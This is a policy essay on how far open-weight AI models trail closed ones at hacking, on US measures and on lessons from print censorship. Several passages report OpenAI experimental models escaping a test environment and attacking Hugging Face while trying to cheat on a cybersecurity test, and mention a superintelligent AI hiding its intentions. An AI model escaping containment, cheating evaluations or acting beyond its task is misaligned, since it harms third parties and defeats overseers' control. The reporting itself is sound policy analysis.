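Muslim printers in the Ottoman Empire began to use Arabic type nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's invention, but open-weight AI models follow closed ones much sooner. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, which test hacking skill. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

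The lag matters because a company with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws in its software before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

### How AISI measured the lag

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background and little knowledge of hacking, while eight called for ten or more years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI averaged each model's success rates and, for each open-weight model, looked for a closed model with a similar average. The lag is the time between their release dates.

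GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the leading closed models for hacking. The range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, while V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

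AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck halfway lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the results probably understate their ability slightly.

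The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

Other testers found similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate the lag of GLM-5.3, Z.AI's successor to GLM-5.2.

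| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
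| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

All these figures describe how long open-weight models took to match past closed models. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon an open-weight model would match them.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

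The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users of its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together before the weights came out, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the highest level of success is running the attacker's own code on the target.

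| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws, out of 41, on which it reached the highest level | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was thus the best open-weight model yet at hacking, but still far behind the closed ones. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because they based it on ExploitBench alone.

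Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. This is plausible, but the test scores would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training Kimi K3 to hack.

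The gap soon narrowed. On 14 August, Z.AI announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI then published the weights. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In their tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, an article on a web-hosting company's blog.

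If that comparison is right, an open-weight model took between four and five months to match, at building attacks, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but an independent test also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the firm's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models. GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview at other tasks, which may explain why Epoch's broader index gives a longer lag.

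### Who can train, host and run them

Only a few companies can train models like these, because training takes many advanced chips. Chinese developers have fewer of these chips than American developers, because the United States restricts chip exports and China makes relatively few. Distillation reduces the need for such chips. Kratsios has also alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia chips covered by the export controls.

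Running a finished model takes far fewer resources than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires a cluster of specialised servers. GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, is about nine times smaller. Its 320 billion parameters need about 0.3 terabytes, which fits on part of one such server. Neither model fits on an ordinary home computer, but a small company could rent the hardware for either. Someone who doesn't want to manage servers can pay a hosting company that has downloaded the weights.

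The licences set few limits. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 allows use, modification and distribution, but that larger hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above certain user or revenue thresholds must also display Moonshot's branding. These conditions do not apply to companies that use the model only internally. Licences also have little effect on criminals, and safeguards do not reliably survive release, because users can alter the model.

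American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close in performance to the best American systems. It also found that the models were hard to trace, because a user can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

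### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk depends on what people could already do without it, as well as on its ability to do harm. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year with existing tools, and publishing a new model would raise that number to 110. The model's marginal risk is 10 attacks a year. If defenders would also use the model to stop 15 attacks a year, publishing it would reduce the total to 95. An estimate of marginal risk alone would leave out that benefit.

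Much of the disagreement is about which models to compare a new open-weight model with. Kimi K3 got about six steps further through the simulated attack than GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, but it added no new ability compared with closed models, four of which had already completed the whole attack. People who use a closed model, however, have to get past its developer's filters and account checks. The British and American institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of the US models to measure their full ability, so the test scores don't measure how much help a criminal would get from the public versions. An equally capable open-weight model adds a lot of risk if closed developers stop most misuse, and less if they stop little.

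The baseline also moves with each release. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the number of attacks by no more than 10 per cent. Three approved models in succession could raise it from 100 to 110, then 121, then 133, a total increase of a third. Measuring every model against a fixed earlier date would avoid this, but it would count abilities that people can get elsewhere against a new model.

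Defenders can lower marginal risk during the capability lag. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before anyone could download a comparable model, and those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 cannot exploit the flaws they repaired. Z.AI's two-week delay gave defenders a little more time, but it was less than a tenth as long as the capability lag of five or six months.

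Nobody has yet measured marginal risk from actual attacks. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that no serious attack had been publicly linked to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a month is short and attackers seldom reveal their tools. The House committee reported that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open-weight models, but not whether the attacker would have failed without one.

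### The directive of 12 June

The US government's most forceful intervention of 2026 concerned closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The Next Web called it the first export-control measure aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic could not practically check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department later withdrew the order.

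The legal basis was doubtful. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the department treated letting a foreigner use the model as exporting it. But a user only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the weights. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds.

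Handing over model weights would probably count as an export, but the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they would be a poor tool against weights that anyone can download. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have created a specific control category for model weights.

Anthropic argued that the order was disproportionate because other models, including GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. This is an argument about marginal risk, and The Next Web pointed out that supporters of open weights made much the same argument a month later. One difference is that GPT-5.5 is also a closed model, so its developer could still monitor users and cut them off.

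### Bills, drafts and recommendations

Congress has considered measures affecting several stages, from training a model to using it. In April, a committee voted 43–0 for H.R. 8283, a bill to stop foreign adversaries extracting key technical features from closed American models (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill targets distillation, so it would affect how Chinese companies train models but would not prevent anyone from publishing weights.

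In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the hosting site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such a power is easier to use against a company running a model as a service than against thousands of private copies.

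Kimi K3 had changed the debate over open weights. PPC Land reported that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and on 24 July technology companies published a letter against restricting open weights. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, is closer to what the companies wanted and would not ban any model. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to help American open models find users, assess models from foreign adversaries, and publish comparisons with American ones.

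The proposal that could most directly stop a release was still being negotiated in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill for the most advanced models. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with such models, and all three keep their best models closed.

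On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published their investigation report. They compared Chinese AI models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

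| Measure | Status | What it restricts or would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department directive, 12 June | Binding order, later withdrawn | Foreigners' access to two closed models |
| H.R. 8283 | Bill, approved in committee in April | Extraction of technical features from closed US models |
| "Kill switch" bill | Bill, announced in July | Operation of models that the government considers risky |
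| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Bill, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September | Nothing directly; supports US open models and assesses foreign ones |
| Senate draft | No published text by 14 September | Release of the most advanced models, if unsafe |
| House chairmen's report, 20 November | Recommendations | Procurement and use of Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure |

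None of the bills was close to becoming law in the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven AI bills that got through committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Z.AI has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies may sell to it but does not stop Americans from downloading its models.

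China may also change its policy. The House committee writes that the Chinese government has promoted open-source AI to gain international influence, but that it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

### The companies' case for openness

The letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that startups, universities and hospitals could build on advanced models without training their own or paying the leading developers' prices. They say competition would lower costs and prevent a few companies from controlling an important technology. Customers, they add, could keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier.

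Supporters of open-weight models accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Closed models can also fail or be broken into, and outsiders are less likely to notice. The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support, because a closed developer's models carried it out and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help defend itself. For this reason, the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls it the most instructive event in the debate. But one successful defence cannot show that open-weight models help defenders more than attackers overall.

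Many of the letter's signatories would lose money if governments restricted open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run the models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers to run them on. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten charge for hosting open-weight models, and Meta and Mistral publish their own. DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation, also signed, as did Lambert's Interconnects AI. The letter grew from 77 signatories to more than 200.

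Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. The letter asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions", so a company could sign it and still want limits on the most capable models.

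### Restriction above a danger threshold

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. This objection also applies to the House chairmen's recommendations, although they are also meant to reduce dependence on China.

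Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do without publishing the model. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. To reduce misuse, he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thinks these tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

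He also disputes the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he expects attackers to have the advantage. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine or treatment would take years. Hacking may be different, because a software company can release a fix much faster. Whether wide access helps defenders could therefore depend on the type of danger, which is a reason to test for each separately.

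Amodei's statement does not give a number or a rule for the threshold. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten runs, and a regulator could reasonably treat that as a pass or a failure. The threshold also stays fixed while models improve. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic's researchers judged in September that GLM-5.3 already had them. Anthropic could therefore support open weights in principle and still oppose the release of every leading open-weight model.

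Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain from rules that held back cheaper competitors. Mishcon de Reya adds that AI companies have themselves faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books, which makes their complaints about distillation harder to accept. It also argues that Anthropic's concern about China is really about which state has the capability, not about safety. None of this shows that Amodei is wrong about the risks. He also supports testing closed models, which would impose costs on Anthropic.

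### Waiting for evidence

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander predicts that open weights will not be sustainable in the long run, but he would not campaign for restrictions yet. He thinks governments react to disasters much more readily than they prepare for them, so fighting the companies now would use up political influence and probably fail. He expects governments to act if criminals cause billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, long before hacking makes the internet unusable.

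He applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most biological attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups have killed nobody. Before AI makes such attackers a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, and a small attack would then bring a strong reaction. He makes an exception for the risk that a superintelligent AI takes control from humans, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. But he thinks open weights add little to that danger, since closed models have stayed about six months ahead, so they would give some warning.

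He also values open weights because they let people own an AI system instead of using one on a company's terms. If defenders can cope with the risks, an early ban would needlessly give up that benefit.

The argument depends on a warning arriving in time. Alexander acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. But he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would make an early warning more likely.

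Even a quick ban after an attack would leave people with the copies they had already downloaded. Waiting until an attack to ban a model is therefore safest where the damage from those copies would be limited and repairable, as Alexander expects for most hacking. It is much riskier for a model that could help start a pandemic, because copies would still be available to help start another.

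## Which findings carry over to open-weight release

Sixteenth-century censors also had to deal with copies that people already owned, but they could make new ones harder to produce. Each new edition needed a printer with a press, type and paper, and an Index worked mainly by frightening printers. Anyone who has a model's published weights can copy them without a printer. A finding about print therefore carries over to open-weight models only if the mechanism behind it also works on weights.

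| Finding | Mechanism in print | Verdict for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bans worked inside a jurisdiction and weakened outside it | Officials could punish only the printers within their reach | Carries over |
| Printing moved elsewhere | Foreign printers could supply what local ones dropped | Carries over in part |
| Competition spread contested books | Newcomers had less to lose and needed something different to sell | Carries over |
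| Vague rules hurt lawful producers and drove away talent | People avoided anything that might be forbidden | Carries over in part |
| Early access to a press brought growth | Books were expensive to move, so a local press gave a local advantage | Does not carry over |
| A manual did harm where others were ready to act on it | Officials who already feared witches gained a procedure | Carries over in part |

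### Bans and borders

After the Paris Index of 1544, the chance that a city's printers would publish a banned author fell by about a third inside France and a fifth outside it. The French authorities could act against printers in Rouen but not in Geneva.

A government has the same kind of power over an AI developer, and probably more of it, because a company that trains large models has known offices, staff and data centres, whereas a sixteenth-century printer could leave his name off a book. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to block foreigners from using two closed models, the company switched them off worldwide. The department lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because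 users could find comparable models elsewhere.

So the finding carries over, but borders help censors less than they used to. Moving a book from Geneva to Paris by road cost money, and officials could seize it on the way, while weights published in Beijing can reach an American computer the same day. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews mean little unless governments can restrict the models that fail them. It also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects an American ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers. A national ban can therefore change who publishes a model without changing what people in that country can download.

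### Why one publisher is enough

Becker and colleagues measured how much less likely each city became to print a banned author. This measure suits books because one edition of 1,000 copies could not supply Europe. For weights, the important figure is the chance that at least one developer anywhere publishes them.

The following calculation is an illustration, and it assumes that cities decide independently of each other. Suppose that a banned author has a 6.5 per cent chance of appearing in any one city in a given decade. With 50 cities, the chance that none of them prints the author is 0.935 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 3.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 96.5 per cent. In general, with n producers who each publish with probability p:

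chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Paris Index cut each city's chance from about 6.5 to about 5 per cent. The effect on the total depends on the number of producers:

| Number of producers | Each has a 6.5% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 28.5% | 22.6% |

The ban makes each producer almost a quarter less likely to publish. The chance that the work appears somewhere hardly changes if there are 50 producers, but falls by about a fifth if there are only five.

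Real producers do not decide independently. Printers copied each other's successes, and a war could stop the presses in a whole region. AI developers' decisions are even more closely linked, because so many developers are under one government. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese.

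Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers can reach a dangerous level of ability, four of them in China and one in the United States. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of publishing its weights within a year, so the chance that at least one publishes is 97 per cent. If the US government stops the American developer, the chance is still 94 per cent. If the Chinese government stops the four Chinese developers, it falls to 50 per cent, and if both governments act, nobody publishes. The number of governments involved therefore matters as much as the number of developers.

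China has not settled its policy. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as the government's usual insistence on both development and security, even where they conflict. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, doubts that Beijing will tolerate the release of ever more powerful models whose safeguards users can easily remove. If Uren is right, two governments together could restrict open-weight releases more effectively than the Catholic authorities restricted printers, who worked in hundreds of cities under dozens of rulers. But this would last only while few developers outside their control could train such models.

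### Customers move faster than developers

The historical evidence that bans moved printing abroad is weak, since the regressions neither confirm nor rule it out. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe a modern case in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* The day after the June order against Anthropic, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls.

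Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to American policy. The order may have influenced their timing and advertising, but it cannot have led to the models themselves, which take more than a day or two to train. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models handled under 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and that by 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. The article came out less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of this growth happened before the order.

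The growth does show that customers have alternatives. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*. Developers have made more than 200,000 models derived from Qwen. The article argues that if American companies stopped publishing weights, other countries would build on Chinese models instead. This is plausible because Chinese models are free to download and already popular, though the article cautions that downloads do not always lead to products.

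Developers are much harder to replace than suppliers of a finished model. A newcomer could equip a printing shop for several years of a craftsman's wages, but few companies can train a leading model. If an American developer held back a model, foreign developers could offer only what they had already trained, which would usually be less capable. Some may also depend on distilling American models. The displacement finding therefore carries over to customers, who can switch models in a day, but only partly to the ability to make models.

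### Newcomers give their weights away

Competition between printers increased the output of Protestant books partly because firms without the city's official contract had less to lose by printing them. Similarly, an AI company with many paying customers for a closed model could lose them by publishing its weights, while a challenger can use free weights to attract attention.

According to Uren, Zixuan Li, Z.AI's director of product, said in November 2025 that companies released weights to contribute to research but also to build acceptance overseas, and that people would use the models only if they were open. Challengers can still earn money while releasing weights. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Alibaba gives Qwen away to bring customers to its cloud service, and that Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its models has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi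 K3.

The mechanism therefore carries over, and it works over a larger area. Dittmar and Seabold studied competition within cities because books were expensive to move. Weights cost almost nothing to move, so a developer in Beijing competes with one in San Francisco. If a government reduced competition at home, for example by licensing only two or three developers, foreign challengers would still have the same reason to publish.

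Competition among AI developers also differs from competition among printers in what it spreads. A printer could choose which of Luther's titles to publish, or sell almanacs instead, but a developer publishes everything a model can do in one set of files. Companies competing to offer the best programming assistant may spread hacking ability as a side effect, because finding a flaw in software and repairing it take many of the same skills. However, five competing models with the same hacking ability add little to the danger from one of them, whereas five editions of a pamphlet reached more readers than one. Competition in open weights therefore increases risk most when it leads someone to publish a more capable model, or to publish it sooner.

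### Unclear rules and lawful users

In Venice, the publishers exposed to the Index lost much more business than the few titles it banned would explain. One likely reason is that they could not tell what the censors would object to next. Developers in the United States face similar uncertainty. Conner (2026) reported in Lawfare in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it. This uncertainty may lead a company to hold back a harmless model, as it likely led Venetian publishers to turn down harmless poems. Nobody has yet measured whether companies have done so.

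Restrictions can also harm lawful users when the people enforcing them cannot tell good uses from bad ones. After OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted to investigate using AI, which meant giving a model the attacker's real commands. Uren reports that the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked this work because their developers could not tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. Company safeguards caused this problem, not a law, but a legal ban on open weights would have removed the alternative.

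The evidence that restrictions drive away talent is weaker, for both print and AI. Notable people did move to cities that printed banned authors, but some of them were the banned authors. The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so a lasting order of this kind could do serious damage. But the June order ended within three weeks, and they give no evidence that anyone left because of it. A rule against publishing weights would probably drive away fewer people, because researchers could still work with the models inside the company.

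The effect on lawful producers therefore carries over, though the size of the Venetian losses does not. Regulators could also reduce the uncertainty by publishing a set of hacking tests and a pass mark. The Church could not do this because "immoral" has no agreed measure. Clear rules would still cause losses, as the burning of the Talmud in Venice showed.

### Growth without local presses

The estimate that cities with early presses grew 60 per cent faster depends on a local advantage. Books were heavy, so they were cheaper near a press. People who lived there could also deal with the merchants and craftsmen the trade attracted. Weights give the place that produces them no such advantage, because a company in Vienna can download a Chinese model as easily as a company in Shanghai can.

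Dittmar's figures can't be used to estimate the economic loss from restricting model weights. He compares cities that had presses with cities that did not. A rule that kept a model's weights private would withhold them from every city at once, so the loss would be to the world economy as a whole. His comparison could not measure such a loss, because some of the extra people in press cities may have moved there from elsewhere.

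Readers without a printed book had to find or buy a manuscript, which took a scribe a great deal of labour, whereas a business without open weights can usually pay for a closed model, which is normally better than an open one. The benefit of release is therefore the advantage of open weights over closed models, which consists of lower prices, privacy and the freedom to adapt the model, and may be worth a lot to some users. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups could never train a leading model themselves, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. But the benefit also depends on the user's equipment because, as Hedlin points out, some open-weight models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware.

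The finding that merchants' manuals were linked to growth suggests that practical knowledge was more valuable to an economy than printed matter in general. It would therefore be reasonable to expect useful open models to matter more than merely popular ones, but the historical estimate cannot be used to predict how much open models would add to growth.

### Manuals and machines

The *Malleus Maleficarum* did harm through officials who already feared witches and had the power to try them. Nuremberg's council had the same knowledge as the courts at Würzburg but executed far fewer people. The book made prosecutions easier to run, but local institutions determined how far they went.

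An open-weight model can likewise reduce the effort of a crime that someone already wants to commit. Kimi K3's testers judged that it still needed a person to direct it and a weakly defended target. Here too the harm depends on a willing user and a weak institution, so better defences at small companies could prevent some of it even if the weights are public.

However, a model leaves less work to its user than a manual does. After reading the *Malleus*, a judge still had to arrest, question and sentence people, and officials seem to have taken years to act on a new edition. A model can carry out many of the steps itself. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models consisted of tens of thousands of automated actions, and nobody had asked the models to attack the company. Unlike the *Malleus*, a model can therefore sometimes do harm that no user intended.

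This difference between a book that persuades or instructs and a model that performs tasks also affects the law. American courts strongly protect speech, and banning a book restricts speech directly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Because models perform tasks, the argument that governments should leave weights alone because censoring books was wrong is weaker. But the same files can also write essays and answer questions about politics, which weakens the argument that governments can restrict weights as easily as weapons.

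The finding carries over in part. Willing users and weak institutions matter just as much for open-weight models, but a dangerous model could do more harm than a manual, and much faster.

### Easier and harder than censoring books

AI is easier to restrict than print for at least two reasons. By 1500, 205 European cities had presses, and any press could reprint a short pamphlet within days. Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, and a government can identify them before they publish anything. Running the largest models also takes servers that most people do not own, whereas a sixteenth-century reader needed only the book, or a neighbour who could read it aloud.

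Models also go out of date, whereas the authorities at Trier could still rely on the *Malleus* in the 1580s, almost a century after Kramer wrote it. A model that is good at hacking becomes less dangerous as companies repair the flaws it can find, and its users will want a newer one. Restricting the next release is therefore useful even when earlier ones are public. But defences in biology take longer to build, so a model that could help make a dangerous virus might stay dangerous for many years.

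Other differences favour the people a government is trying to restrict. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and every copy works exactly like the original. No government could find and delete every copy of a popular model. Users can also remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, whereas a printer who changed a text usually had to set the type again.

Together, these differences suggest that a restriction is most likely to work before publication, while there are few developers, and is very unlikely to work afterwards.

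### Decades and months

Restrictions on release mostly delay the spread of AI abilities. If open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months, preventing one developer from publishing might delay an ability's spread by a few months, until another developer reaches the same level. The studies of the Indexes cannot show what such a delay would be worth.

Becker and colleagues recorded whether a city's printers issued at least one edition of an author in a given decade. Suppose a printer in Lyon planned an edition for February 1545 and the Paris Index made him wait until August. He still printed the author between 1544 and 1553, so the data show no effect. Even a five-year delay would usually go undetected, so a ban that delayed printing by a useful amount would appear to have had no effect.

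The printing of banned authors stayed lower for decades after the Paris Index, but a ban on releasing a model would not necessarily hold back its abilities for that long. Printers' refusal to publish an author's books did not lead anyone to write replacements, whereas AI developers keep working independently towards the same abilities.

To judge how much a delay is worth, a government needs current evidence on how quickly defenders use the time. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find flaws, which suggests that even a few months can be valuable in computer security. The same delay might achieve much less against a biological threat.

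### Points of control after publication

Once weights are public, governments can still act on some of the things people need to use them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The table lists the main possibilities.

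| Point of control | What a government can do | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | Limit who can train or run the largest models | Users of smaller models, and people who already have the hardware |
| Hosting companies | Hold them responsible for the models they run | Users with their own servers, and hosts abroad |
| Government purchasing | Keep a model out of official systems and contracts | Everyone who does not sell to the government |
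| The next release | Stop or delay a newer model | Users satisfied with the present one, and foreign developers |

Controls on chips have attracted the most argument. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that well-designed limits on chips, networking equipment and advanced memory delay China's ability to train leading models and give the United States time to spread its own (FDD, 2025). Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. This does not show that the controls failed, because without them the gap might have narrowed faster. The comparison lacks the unaffected group that a difference-in-differences design would use. Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that the controls impose real costs and delays but cannot determine which country leads.

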